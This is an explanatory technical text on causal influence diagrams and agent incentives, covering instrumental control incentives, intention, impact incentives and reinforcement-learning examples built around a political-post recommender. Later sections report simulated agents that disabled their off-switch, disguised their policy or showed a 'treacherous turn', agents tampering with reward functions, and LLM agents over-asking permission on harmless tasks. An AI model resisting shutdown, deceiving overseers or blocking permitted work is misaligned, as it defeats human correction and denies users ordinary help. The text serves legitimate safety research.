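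In the new diagram, the utility node is predicted clicks, which has incoming arrows from the posts and from the model of original opinions. The posts still have an arrow to the influenced opinions, but no path leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so by Theorem 18 no model that fits this diagram has an ICI on them. A model that fits the diagram can still have one on predicted clicks, which gives the algorithm an incentive to find posts the user would like.

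In the recommender with one post, real clicks were $U = 2 + 3O - D$, with an opinion $O$ that followed the post. Suppose the user's original opinion is mild, or 0. The predicted clicks are then

$$\hat{U} = 2 + 3 \cdot 0 - D = 2 - D.$$

| Post | Real clicks | Clicks predicted from the original opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Political, $D = 1$ | 4 | 1 |
| Apolitical, $D = 0$ | 2 | 2 |

The best choice changes from the political post to the apolitical one. Resetting the influenced opinion has no effect on $\hat{U}$ whichever post the recommender shows. The company gets two fewer real clicks as a result of the change.

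The recommender with three kinds of user shows more clearly where the lost clicks come from. If the 20% who always have strong opinions started with them and everyone else started with mild ones, showing political posts to everybody now scores $0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.2$ predicted clicks, against 4 for apolitical posts. A redesigned recommender that can tell strong original opinions from mild ones still personalises its posts, showing political posts to the 20% and apolitical posts to the rest, which scores 4.8. The earlier recommender, which maximised real clicks and could see the kind of user, averaged 6.4. The gap of 1.6 comes entirely from the 40% of users whose opinions political posts would have changed, each of whom now clicks four times instead of eight.

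Koen Holtman works through a longer sequence in a comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post that criticises the redesign. An algorithm picks five posts in advance and suggests them one at a time, and the user either clicks on each one or leaves. Users click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it changes their opinion so much that they click on every panda post that follows. Five panda posts bring an expected $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ clicks, while five cat posts bring about 0.97, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the algorithm instead maximises the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, every panda post has a 40% chance of a click, the five together score about 0.66, and the algorithm shows cats.

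None of this works unless the predictor leaves out the effect of changed opinions, and the diagram can't show whether it does. Suppose someone trains the predictor on records of real clicks from the one-post recommender. Users who saw the political post clicked four times and the others twice, so the predictor learns

$$\hat{U} = 2 + 2D.$$

A recommender that maximises this prediction shows the political post, as before. The diagram is the same as for the good predictor, with no arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, so by Theorem 18 there is again no ICI on influenced opinions, because changing a real user's opinion would not change the prediction. But the predictor now includes the past effect of posts on opinions, and the recommender acts on it.

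Carey and colleagues therefore require the click prediction to exclude the effect of opinion changes. They suggest two ways to do this. One is to use a predictor that assumes independence between posts, so that having seen one post makes no difference to the predicted clicks on another. The other is to train the predictor on data in which each user has seen only one post, so that no earlier post can have changed the user's opinions. The second method also requires users to decide whether to click before the post affects them. In the one-post recommender the opinion changes at once, so training on one post per user would produce the bad predictor above.

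Holtman doubts the first method because its independence assumption is false in practice. He thinks the second would work but would leave the company with much less training data, and so perhaps much worse recommendations. He adds that the redesign needs a fairly accurate model of each user's original opinions, which is hard to build from one person's past clicks. Companies would have to pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate the opinions people started with from those they acquired by using the service.

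A later version in Carey's thesis replaces the prediction with *hypothetical clicks*, which are the clicks the user would give if they had first seen content that did not change their preferences. This states more exactly what the objective should count. Nobody can observe hypothetical clicks because they are counterfactual, but Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who give one set of assumptions under which a designer can infer them from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour over long sequences of interaction.

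Even with a good predictor, *proxies* remain a problem. These are variables that change together, so that influencing one amounts to influencing the other. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Armstrong and Gorman illustrate this with a mobile game whose algorithm chooses opponents for new players to increase their spending. It can match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive sword. The beginner loses, credits the sword and buys one. Suppose the designers apply the same redesign and reward the algorithm for purchases predicted from the beginner's original ranking of the items. A match also teaches the beginner about the game, which also affects purchases. If knowledge and rankings tend to change together, an algorithm that selects opponents for what they teach may end up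 selecting the ones who distort the rankings.

Designers could respond by also holding the player's knowledge at its original value, then doing the same for the next variable that turns out to matter. Holtman notes that each step leaves the algorithm less able to raise purchases at all, and that anyone willing to go that far could more easily pick the opponents at random.

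## How it differs from value of control, intention and side effects

The instrumental control incentive (ICI) grew out of a simpler idea. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, looked for the variables that an agent would like to be able to set. In their terms, an agent has an *intervention incentive* on $X$ if it could reach a higher expected utility by choosing $X$ directly as well as making its usual decision. Decision analysts already had a name for this condition, positive *value of control*, and the 2021 paper went back to that name. In symbols, the condition is

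$$\max_{g}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{g}\,] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \;>\; 0.$$

The second term is the best the agent can do with its decision alone. In the first term, the agent also chooses $g$, a new function for computing $X$ from the same parents and exogenous variable as before.

Carey and colleagues objected that this condition includes events an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could make the opponent resign. The 2020 preprint therefore introduced the control incentive, later renamed the ICI, which covers only what an agent's decision can influence.

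Everitt and colleagues gave a partial answer in their 2019 paper. They accepted that if a diagram is literally correct, an agent can't influence a variable that its decision doesn't reach, just as people can't change the strength of gravity. But a diagram is usually an approximation, and agents may find routes that the modeller left out. In the game Super Mario, for example, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward without finishing the game. So value of control is still worth checking if the diagram may be missing arrows, because it indicates which variables an agent would exploit if it found a way to reach them.

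### A path from the variable to utility

Value of control has its own graphical test, Theorem 16 in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues. A diagram admits positive value of control on $X$ if and only if a directed path from $X$ to a utility node remains after removing every information link that an optimal policy can do without. The path does not have to start at the decision, but it may pass through it.

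The links to delete are those from *nonrequisite* observations. An observation is nonrequisite if the arrows guarantee that it carries no information about any utility the decision can affect, once the agent knows its decision and its other observations.

The 2019 paper illustrates this with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. The system receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so its information link is removed. No path then leads from the estimate to fitness, so the system can't gain by controlling it. The link from the step count stays. Changing the step count doesn't directly improve fitness, but a more accurate count would lead to better recommendations, so the system could gain from an update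 to the tracker's firmware. It could also gain by controlling how much the user exercises, which affects fitness independently of the recommendation. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise, but dirtying them by other means wouldn't improve fitness, so the system can't gain by controlling them.

In the fuller diagram of the content recommender, every node except the decision has a path to clicks. The diagram therefore admits value of control even on the user's original opinions and the model of those opinions, although it admits no ICI on either.

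If a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable $X$, it also admits positive value of control on $X$. The path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility contains no information links, so it remains when information links are deleted to test for value of control.

### An agent that already has the control it wants

The same implication fails for individual models. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let

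$$X = D, \qquad U = X.$$

The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. Resetting $X$ to its value under $d=0$ lowers utility to 0, so there is an ICI on $X$. But the value of control is zero, because $X$ is already at its best value.

If the agent's influence is less reliable, so that $X$ copies the decision with probability $p$ and is otherwise 0, the best expected utility is $p$, and resetting $X$ lowers it to 0. The agent therefore gains $p$ from the influence it has. Direct control of $X$ would raise its expected utility to 1, a further gain of $1-p$. As $p$ approaches 1, this value of control falls to 0, although the agent's utility still depends on $X$ as much as before. A designer who measured only value of control would find no problem in a recommender that already shaped its users' opinions in whatever way maximized its utility.

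Both quantities can be positive. In the one-post recommender, where $U = 2 + 3O - D$, the political post gets 4 clicks, of which 3 depend on its effect on the user's opinion. If the recommender could set the opinion directly, it would make the opinion strong, show the apolitical post and get 5 clicks, so the value of control is 1 click.

A variable can also have value of control without an ICI, even if it lies on a path from the decision to utility. The users who click more only when they are furious are an example. No available post changes their mood enough to affect their clicks, but the recommender would still gain from a way to make them furious.

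### Acting because of an effect or in spite of it

The definition of an ICI also covers influence that lowers utility. A small example is

$$X = D, \qquad U = 3D - X.$$

Choosing 1 gives $3 - 1 = 2$, and choosing 0 gives 0, so the agent chooses 1. If $X$ went back to 0 while the decision stayed at 1, utility would rise to 3. Since 3 differs from 2, there is an ICI on $X$. Controlling $X$ directly would also raise utility by 1. But the agent does not choose 1 in order to change $X$, since that change lowers its utility by 1.

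In the model with $U = X$, the agent chooses 1 because of that choice's effect on $X$. We need a definition of intention to distinguish the two cases.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a definition of intention in 2015. They hypothetically delete nodes from an influence diagram to find which ones the agent intends to control. An agent with $U = 3D - X$ would presumably still choose $D = 1$ if $X$ were deleted, so $X$ would not be one of them. Everitt and colleagues describe this concept as more refined than the ICI because it includes only the nodes that determine what the optimal policy does. However, they say the definition is not properly formal and may not apply to every diagram.

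*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want to start the fire just as much, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows that the fire will do so.

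For a single variable $X$, an agent with policy $\pi$ and an alternative policy $\hat\pi$, the main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_\pi}].$$

On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but $X$ takes the value that the actual policy would have given it. With $U = X$, the alternative is to choose 0. If $X$ stays at 1, choosing 0 still gives a utility of 1, as good as what the agent gets now, so the agent intends its effect on $X$. With $U = 3D - X$, choosing 0 while $X$ stays at 1 gives $-1$, which is worse than the 2 it gets now, so the agent does not intend the effect.

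The full definition allows the guarantee to cover several variables, provided that no smaller set would be enough. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because a guarantee of the three benefits is enough without it.

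This work builds on a 2018 paper by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who defined intending to influence a variable and used that to define intending a particular value of it. They require the value to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues object to this, using the example of a recommender that maximises watch time. Its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the recommender, although it cannot make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, whereas under the 2024 definition it intends the viewing that its choice of content causes.

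### Two ways to test for intention

The test by Ward and colleagues adds a guaranteed effect to the alternative policy. Carey calls this *additive intent* and proposes a counterpart, *subtractive intent*, which removes the effect from the optimal policy. There is subtractive intent if an optimal policy $\pi^*$, without its influence on $X$, would do no better than some worse policy $\pi'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi'}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,\mathcal{U}\,].$$

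The left side is the kind of nested counterfactual used to define an instrumental control incentive (ICI). An ICI only requires it to differ from the utility of the optimal policy, in either direction, while subtractive intent requires it to be no higher than the utility of the alternative.

The table below gives the expected utilities for the two small models and for the earlier recommender that cannot distinguish its three kinds of user. In the recommender, $X$ is the user's opinion, the optimal choice is to show political posts, and the alternative is to show apolitical ones.

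| Model | Optimal choice | Alternative | Alternative, with $X$ as under the optimal choice | Optimal choice, with $X$ as under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = D$, $U = X$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $X = D$, $U = 3D - X$ | 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Three kinds of user | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Every row has an ICI on $X$. Both definitions of intent correctly apply to $U = X$ and not to $U = 3D - X$, but they give different results for the recommender. Without their effect on opinions, political posts would do worse than apolitical ones, so there is subtractive intent to change opinions. There is no additive intent, because even if the same opinions were guaranteed, apolitical posts would get only 4 clicks, compared with 5.6 for political posts.

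Subtractive intent seems to fit this case better. The recommender would stop showing political posts if they no longer changed opinions, and it is natural to say that it shows them in order to change opinions. Additive intent doesn't count this change as intended, because strong opinions are useful to the recommender only when it also shows political posts.

### Whose model, and which policy

Intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Assessing intention therefore requires a model of the world as the agent sees it, whereas the analysis of ICIs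 uses a model of the agent's real environment.

Intention can also concern a particular outcome, whereas an ICI concerns a variable. If a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, there can be an ICI on whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails, the surgeon has not intended the patient's death.

Intention depends on the policy an agent actually follows, while an ICI has to be present under every optimal policy. In the subscription app, there is no ICI on whether users are hooked, because being useful keeps them equally well. Suppose the agent gets them hooked, and compare this with a policy of neither hooking users nor being useful. If users were going to be hooked anyway, the second policy would keep just as many subscribers, so the agent intends to hook its users under Ward and colleagues' definition. An intention can therefore exist without an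 ICI. The reverse is also possible.

Despite these differences, the graphical test is the same. Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an agent to intend an outcome of $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. Without such a path, guaranteeing the outcome of $X$ does not change the utility of any alternative, so the requirement that no smaller set would suffice excludes $X$. If there is such a path, the copying model from the proof of Theorem 18 produces both the intention and the ICI. This is the model $U = X$ with more steps between the decision and the utility.

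A designer who removes the path therefore rules out both, unless the agent wrongly believes the path exists, in which case it could still try to influence $X$. If the path is present, we cannot tell from the diagram whether the agent would act because of the action's effect on $X$ or in spite of it, since $U = X$ and $U = 3D - X$ both fit a diagram with arrows from $D$ to $X$, from $D$ to $U$ and from $X$ to $U$.

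### Effects that play no part in the agent's success

Bob's fire destroys Alice's car, but the car has no effect on Bob's utility. The smallest model of such a side effect is

$$X = D, \qquad U = D.$$

The agent chooses 1, so $X$ becomes 1. Resetting $X$ leaves utility at 1, so there is no ICI, and there is no intention or value of control either. Yet every optimal policy changes $X$, which may do a lot of harm.

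The redesigned recommender, which maximises clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, can have side effects of this kind. Carey points out that the most persuasive videos may also be those the user would have clicked on before any change in preferences. Suppose a user with mild opinions already enjoys political posts, so that the predicted clicks are $2 + D$, and seeing the political post still makes the user's opinion strong. The recommender shows the political post and changes the user's opinion, although it gains nothing from the change.

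To cover such cases, Carey's thesis and the 2025 revision of the preprint introduce the *impact incentive*. It requires a baseline policy $\pi'$ for comparison, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, there are some exogenous values $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(X^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c.$$

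Here $X^{\pi}$ is the value of $X$ under the optimal policy and $X^{\pi'}$ is its value under the baseline. As printed in the thesis, the definition applies only to variables that are *not* downstream of the decision. This must be a mistake, because no policy can change such variables, and the theorem that follows requires $X$ to be downstream.

According to that theorem, a diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. They can be on separate branches, as when $U = D$. The utility node has to be downstream because otherwise the agent's choice would not affect its utility. Every policy would then be optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact compared with itself.

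The result for a model depends on the baseline. The redesigned recommender has an impact on the user's opinion if the baseline is apolitical posts, but not if it is political posts. An impact incentive also doesn't show why the agent changes $X$. If the baseline is to choose 0, all three small models have an impact incentive on $X$, whether the agent uses the change, tolerates it or is indifferent to it.

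The law can hold people responsible for side effects. Ward and colleagues aim to capture what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Indirect intent covers side effects that are almost certain to follow, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. Showing that an agent has no ICI on a variable, and no direct intent to influence it, may not settle whether someone is to blame for the effect.

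Penalising a side effect can discourage it, but the penalty makes $X$ matter to the agent. Suppose a designer subtracts $2X$ in the last model, so that $U = D - 2X$. Choosing 1 now gives $-1$, so the agent chooses 0 and leaves $X$ at 0. If $X$ were 1, as it would have been under the other choice, while $D$ stayed at 0, utility would fall to $-2$. The penalty has therefore prevented the side effect and created an ICI on $X$. Carey notes that impact penalties in general create ICIs, because they give the agent a reason to keep the variable close to its baseline. An ICI can therefore be what a designer wants, whereas an objective that ignores a protected variable creates no ICI on it and leaves side effects possible.

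A *response incentive* concerns influence in the opposite direction, from $X$ to the agent's decision. It is present on $X$ if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on $X$. Designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the agent stops when someone presses it, but not on an applicant's race.

The table below sets out what each concept asks and its graphical test for a diagram with one decision.

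| Concept | Question about $X$ | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control (the 2019 "intervention incentive") | Could the agent get more utility if it could set $X$ directly? | A path from $X$ to a utility, after deleting information links from nonrequisite observations |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, would utility change if $X$ were as another decision would have made it? | A path from the decision through $X$ to a utility |
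| Intention, additive or subtractive | Is the effect on $X$ part of the agent's reason for choosing its policy over another? | A path from the decision through $X$ to a utility |
| Impact incentive | Does every optimal policy move $X$ away from its value under a baseline policy? | A path from the decision to $X$, and a path from the decision to a utility |
| Response incentive | Does the decision depend on $X$ under every optimal policy? | A path from $X$ to the decision, after deleting information links from nonrequisite observations |

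## Drawing reinforcement learning as a single decision

The path criterion applies only to diagrams with one decision, so a modeller using it for reinforcement learning (RL) has to treat either a single action or the agent's whole policy as that decision. The criterion can give different results for the same rewards depending on which the modeller chooses.

### Unrolling the process

A Markov decision process runs in a loop, but a causal influence diagram (CID) can't contain loops, so the modeller *unrolls* the process by drawing a new copy of each variable for every step. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) starts from an unrolled diagram and modifies it to represent several proposals for safe AI.

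Number the variables so that action $a_i$ leads to state $s_i$, which yields reward $r_i$. The agent chooses $a_i$ after seeing the previous state, $s_{i-1}$, so every step has the same four arrows:

$$s_{i-1} \to a_i, \qquad s_{i-1} \to s_i, \qquad a_i \to s_i, \qquad s_i \to r_i.$$

The first is an information link. (Some papers give an action the same number as the state before it, which shifts the indices by one.)

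Each action needs only one information link, from the current state, if the agent already knows the transition and reward functions, because that state then contains everything relevant from the past. If the agent has to learn these functions, the 2019 paper adds nodes for their unknown parameters and information links from past states and rewards, which are evidence about the parameters. The parameters have no incoming arrows, so the diagram never admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on them, even if knowing their values would be useful to the agent.

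Everitt, Carey and colleagues work through a one-step process in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. In the numbering used here, it has an initial state $s_0$, an action $a_1$, a new state $s_1$ and a reward $r_1$. An optimal agent responds to $s_0$ and would gain from controlling it, but its action comes too late to affect it. The instrumental control incentives are on $s_1$ and $r_1$.

### One action as the decision

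With more steps, the modeller can pick one action $a_i$ as the decision and use fixed policies for all the others. Each later action is then an ordinary variable, and the information link into it becomes an ordinary causal arrow.

Ordinary RL trains $a_i$ on the present reward and all later ones. It looks for the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \;\Big|\; s_{i-1}, a_i\Big],$$

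where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The utility nodes for this decision are therefore $r_i, r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$, and each of these rewards $r_j$ lies at the end of a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

By Theorem 18, the diagram admits an ICI on every state and every reward from step $i$ onwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a short-sighted training method, proves this result for ordinary RL in the same way. It states that the agent "has" these incentives, but a proof from paths shows only that the diagram admits them.

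Later actions can also lie on paths from an earlier action to utility, for example $a_i \to s_i \to a_{i+1} \to s_{i+1} \to r_{i+1}$. An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on its own future choices, and may gain by changing its situation so that it later chooses differently.

For example, suppose a recommender shows a user ten posts a day for two days, either all political or all apolitical. The user starts with mild opinions. Political posts make them strong, but only after the user has finished clicking for the day. As in the earlier recommender example, a user with strong opinions clicks on eight political posts, a user with mild opinions clicks on two, and both click on four apolitical posts. Each state records the day's clicks and the user's opinion at the end of the day, and the reward is the number of clicks that day.

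| Day 1 | Day 2 | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Political | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Political | Apolitical | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Apolitical | Political | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Apolitical | Apolitical | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose that on day 2 the recommender shows political posts if the user's opinions are strong and apolitical posts otherwise. Political posts on day 1 are then worth $2 + 8\gamma$ and apolitical ones $4 + 4\gamma$, so the recommender changes the user's opinions if $\gamma$ is above one half.

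The ICI on opinion is present unless $\gamma$ is zero, even when discounting means that changing opinions would lower the return. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, for example, the recommender shows apolitical posts on day 1 and leaves opinions alone. But if the user somehow had the strong opinions that political posts would have produced, the return would rise from $4 + 4\gamma$ to $4 + 8\gamma$.

The result also depends on the policy that the modeller assumes for day 2. If the recommender always shows apolitical posts on day 2, the user will click four times whatever their opinions are, and there is no ICI on opinion on day 1. Suppose instead that it shows political posts to a user with strong opinions with probability $q$, and apolitical ones otherwise. Without discounting, showing political posts on day 1 gives an expected total of $6 + 4q$ clicks, compared with 8 for apolitical posts, so changing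 the user's opinions increases the total if $q$ is more than one half. An agent that learns from scratch could start with a low $q$ and raise it as it discovers how users with strong opinions click. As $q$ rose, the agent would gain more from changing opinions on day 1, even though the user and the rewards stayed the same.

One way to choose the later policy is to work backwards from the last step, finding the best action there first. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* illustrates this with a consumer who lives for two periods. In the second period the consumer does best to spend everything, so the only real decision is how much to spend in the first. Savings carry the effect of that decision into the second period, so they lie on a path to utility. Working backwards gives the incentives of an agent that will act optimally later on, which may differ from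 those of an agent halfway through training.

### The whole policy as the decision

The other option is to add a node $\Pi$ for the agent's policy, with an arrow to every action, and make it the only decision node. Each action is then an ordinary variable that depends on the policy and the previous state. Everitt and colleagues draw RL this way when they study agents whose actions a user can override, because such agents don't fully control what they do.

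If utility is the sum of all rewards, every state after $s_0$ lies on a path such as $\Pi \to a_1 \to s_1 \to r_1$. The diagram also contains paths that run through one day's state to a later day's reward, even if each reward covers only its own day.

The two-day recommender has rewards of this kind, since $r_1$ counts only the clicks on day 1 and $r_2$ only those on day 2. The best total is still 10, from political posts on both days. Resetting the user's opinion after day 1 to mild, its value under the alternative policy of always showing apolitical posts, lowers the total from 10 to 6 if the recommender responds with apolitical posts on day 2, or to 4 if it still shows political posts. The total changes under every optimal policy, so there is an ICI on opinion.

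Now suppose the training method credits each action only with that day's clicks. On day 1, apolitical posts get four clicks and political ones get two, so the recommender learns to show apolitical posts. The user's opinions stay mild, and the same comparison favours apolitical posts on day 2, which brings the total to eight clicks.

Both versions have the same user, posts and rewards, but they behave differently because in one of them the first action gets credit for the second day's clicks. A designer therefore can't make an agent short-sighted just by giving it rewards that depend on immediate results. For example, an evolutionary algorithm that kept the policies with the most total clicks would select the one that changes opinions.

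In the action-level diagram, $r_2$ is not a utility node for $a_1$ under short-sighted training, so the path from $a_1$ through opinion to utility disappears. The policy-level diagram can't represent this change because it has only one decision, with every reward attached to it. To show the effect of short-sighted training, a modeller has to draw the actions as separate decisions, each with its own utility.

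### What the algorithm takes into account

Different algorithms can also require different diagrams for the same environment. In their study of overridden actions, Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of algorithm. Black-box optimisation, which includes evolutionary methods, tries out whole policies and so captures every causal effect on the outcome. Q-learning estimates the return from each action assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, without being overridden. SARSA bases its estimate on the next action instead of the best one. The version called virtual SARSA uses the action the agent chose, while empirical SARSA uses the action that took place after any override.

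Everitt and colleagues used the diagrams to predict how each algorithm would respond to possible interruption, and they confirmed the predictions in small simulated worlds. Black-box optimisation produced agents that disabled their off-switch and disguised their policy. Empirical SARSA produced agents that disabled the switch but did not disguise their policy. Agents trained by Q-learning or virtual SARSA did neither. In one world, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before it could be deployed, and black-box optimisation led to something like a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well only until it is free to act.

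Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, where even one algorithm allows two diagrams. A Q-learner solves a problem with one action. The obvious diagram treats the whole program as the agent, with reward as its utility, and there is a path $a_1 \to s_1 \to r_1$. But the program has a part that simply looks up the expected reward of each action,

$$q(s_0, a_1) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_1 \mid s_0, a_1\,],$$

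and picks the action with the highest value. If the modeller treats that part as the agent, its utility is the number it looks up, which depends only on $s_0$ and $a_1$. The new state $s_1$ is no longer on a path to utility, so the ICI on it disappears and the agent's influence on it counts as a side effect.

Drawing reinforcement learning as a single decision does not change the physical system. In the two-day recommender, the stored values for day 1 would be 10 for political posts and 8 for apolitical ones, and the 10 already includes the extra clicks that strong opinions bring on day 2. The part that picks the larger value has no incentive to change opinions, yet it changes them in the way that earns the most clicks. The click predictor trained on real clicks had the same flaw.

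Carey would like a principled rule for which variables to treat as decisions. He mentions work by Kenton and colleagues that might lead to one, but notes that it also depends on how the modeller classifies variables. For safety purposes, it seems sensible to count everything that training adjusts as part of the agent. Here that includes the stored values, so the path reappears.

### Incentives with several decisions

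Treating one action as the decision does not specify what the agent does at the others. Carey's thesis extends the definition of an ICI to several decisions. The extended definition can require an ICI under at least one policy for the other decisions or under every policy, and it can consider all policies or only optimal ones. These two choices give four versions, with "E" for "there exists" and "A" for "all".

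His example is a combination lock with two dials, numbered from 0 to 9, that opens at 9–9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and its utility is 1 if the lock opens. If the first dial is at 9, moving the second away from 9 lowers utility from 1 to 0. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays shut wherever the second is, so there is no ICI on the second dial.

| Version | Policies for the other decisions under which there must be an ICI | Present on the second dial? |
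|---|---|---|
| E-pre-optimal | At least one policy | Yes |
| E-optimal | At least one optimal policy | Yes |
| A-optimal | Every optimal policy | Yes |
| A-pre-optimal | Every policy | No |

Each version implies all those above it in the table. The recommender's day-1 incentive on opinion is likewise present under every optimal policy, since they all show political posts on day 2 to a user with strong opinions, but absent under a policy that always shows apolitical posts on day 2. The pre-optimal versions are useful for agents still in training, whose policies may be far from optimal.

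Carey proves that the ordinary path test can rule out all four. The modeller turns every decision but one into an ordinary variable and looks for a path from the remaining decision through $X$ to a utility. If there is no such path, no choice of policies for the other decisions can create an ICI on $X$. As before, a path doesn't prove that there is an ICI. Whether there is one may now depend on the other policies as well as on the environment.

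More recent work on sequential decisions focuses less on incentives than on representing and solving larger problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* extends the structural causal influence model (SCIM) with limits on what the agent can choose and with open inputs, so that a modeller can join small models into larger ones. Repeating such a model over time, with a variable for discounting, gives a *structural causal decision process*. It can represent an agent with limited memory, and a discount factor that changes with circumstances. If the agent's actions affect the discount factor, that factor lies on a path from those actions to utility, so the agent may have an ICI on how much its later rewards count.

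### When the graph is wrong

According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, an accurate diagram should have a directed path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. It also mustn't imply that correlated variables are independent.

Omitting an arrow is the most dangerous error, because it can hide an incentive. The basic RL diagram assumes that the reward function never changes. In reality, a computer or a person calculates the reward, and an agent might be able to interfere with either. The 2019 paper adds a node for the reward function at each step, and the resulting diagram shows that the agent may gain by altering that function instead of doing its task.

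Another of the paper's examples is a system that predicts share prices. If traders see its predictions first, they affect the prices it is scored against, though its designers might assume they don't. If the system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt, which would give the system a perfect score.

Carey points out that an agent's policy can also have effects along routes missing from the original graph if another agent observes the policy and responds strategically.

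Combining several variables into one node causes a milder problem. In the two-day recommender, $s_1$ contains both the clicks on day 1 and the user's opinion. Under short-sighted training, the path $a_1 \to s_1 \to r_1$ remains, so the diagram admits an ICI on the whole state. If the state is split into two nodes, only the clicks lead to $r_1$, so the diagram admits no ICI on opinion. Merging variables can therefore wrongly suggest an incentive on one of them, but it can't hide an incentive, because any path through part of the state is also a path through the whole.

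How finely to divide the variables is partly a matter of judgement. The 2019 paper describes a trade-off between showing detail and showing the big picture. A comment on the progress post suggests that a generalisation of Markov decision processes, with a causal model inside every state, could allow more of both.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that causal relations are harder to handle when they change over time. If a user deletes the app after the first day, the second day's posts have no effect on them. A modeller can draw every arrow that might ever be active. The test is then still reliable when it rules out an incentive, but it rules out fewer. This approach fails if either of two variables can affect the other, depending on which event happens first, because the arrows would form a loop. Carey suggests developing similar tests for probability trees, which branch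 at each event and so don't need one fixed graph.

Everitt and colleagues respond to the concern that a diagram's structure may be unknown by arguing that the arrows often follow from design choices. Designers of an RL system know which rewards their training method credits to an action, and that alone determined whether the first day's posts had a path through opinion to utility. They are less likely to know whether the agent can reach the machine that computes the reward.

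Carey thinks the tests work best when experts know what affects what but not how strongly. Experts who know less than that can't draw the graph. When plenty of experimental data is available, it may be possible to measure the property of interest directly, without a graph.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

Capable AI systems may have learned a lot about the causal structure of their environments. Carey cites a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned this structure to perform well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. He adds that real systems don't perform well under every change, and that whatever they have learned may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

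A simpler approach is to ask a language model to draw the diagram. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), agents based on language models do this before carrying out tasks on a phone or running code. The agent builds a CID with functions based on the PyCID library, and the researchers' software adds a written version to the agent's prompt. The agent consults the diagram before acting and can revise it as it learns more.

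Agents that used the diagrams refused more of the dangerous tasks. In a set of 4,050 tests with harmful code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47% with the diagrams, 31% with a prompt to put safety first, and 18% with a basic prompt. The harmful code still had its intended effect in 42% of the tests. On a benchmark of explicitly harmful requests, the gain over existing safety prompts was smaller. The agents also did somewhat worse on harmless phone tasks, partly because they asked for permission before reading text messages that the user had told them to search.

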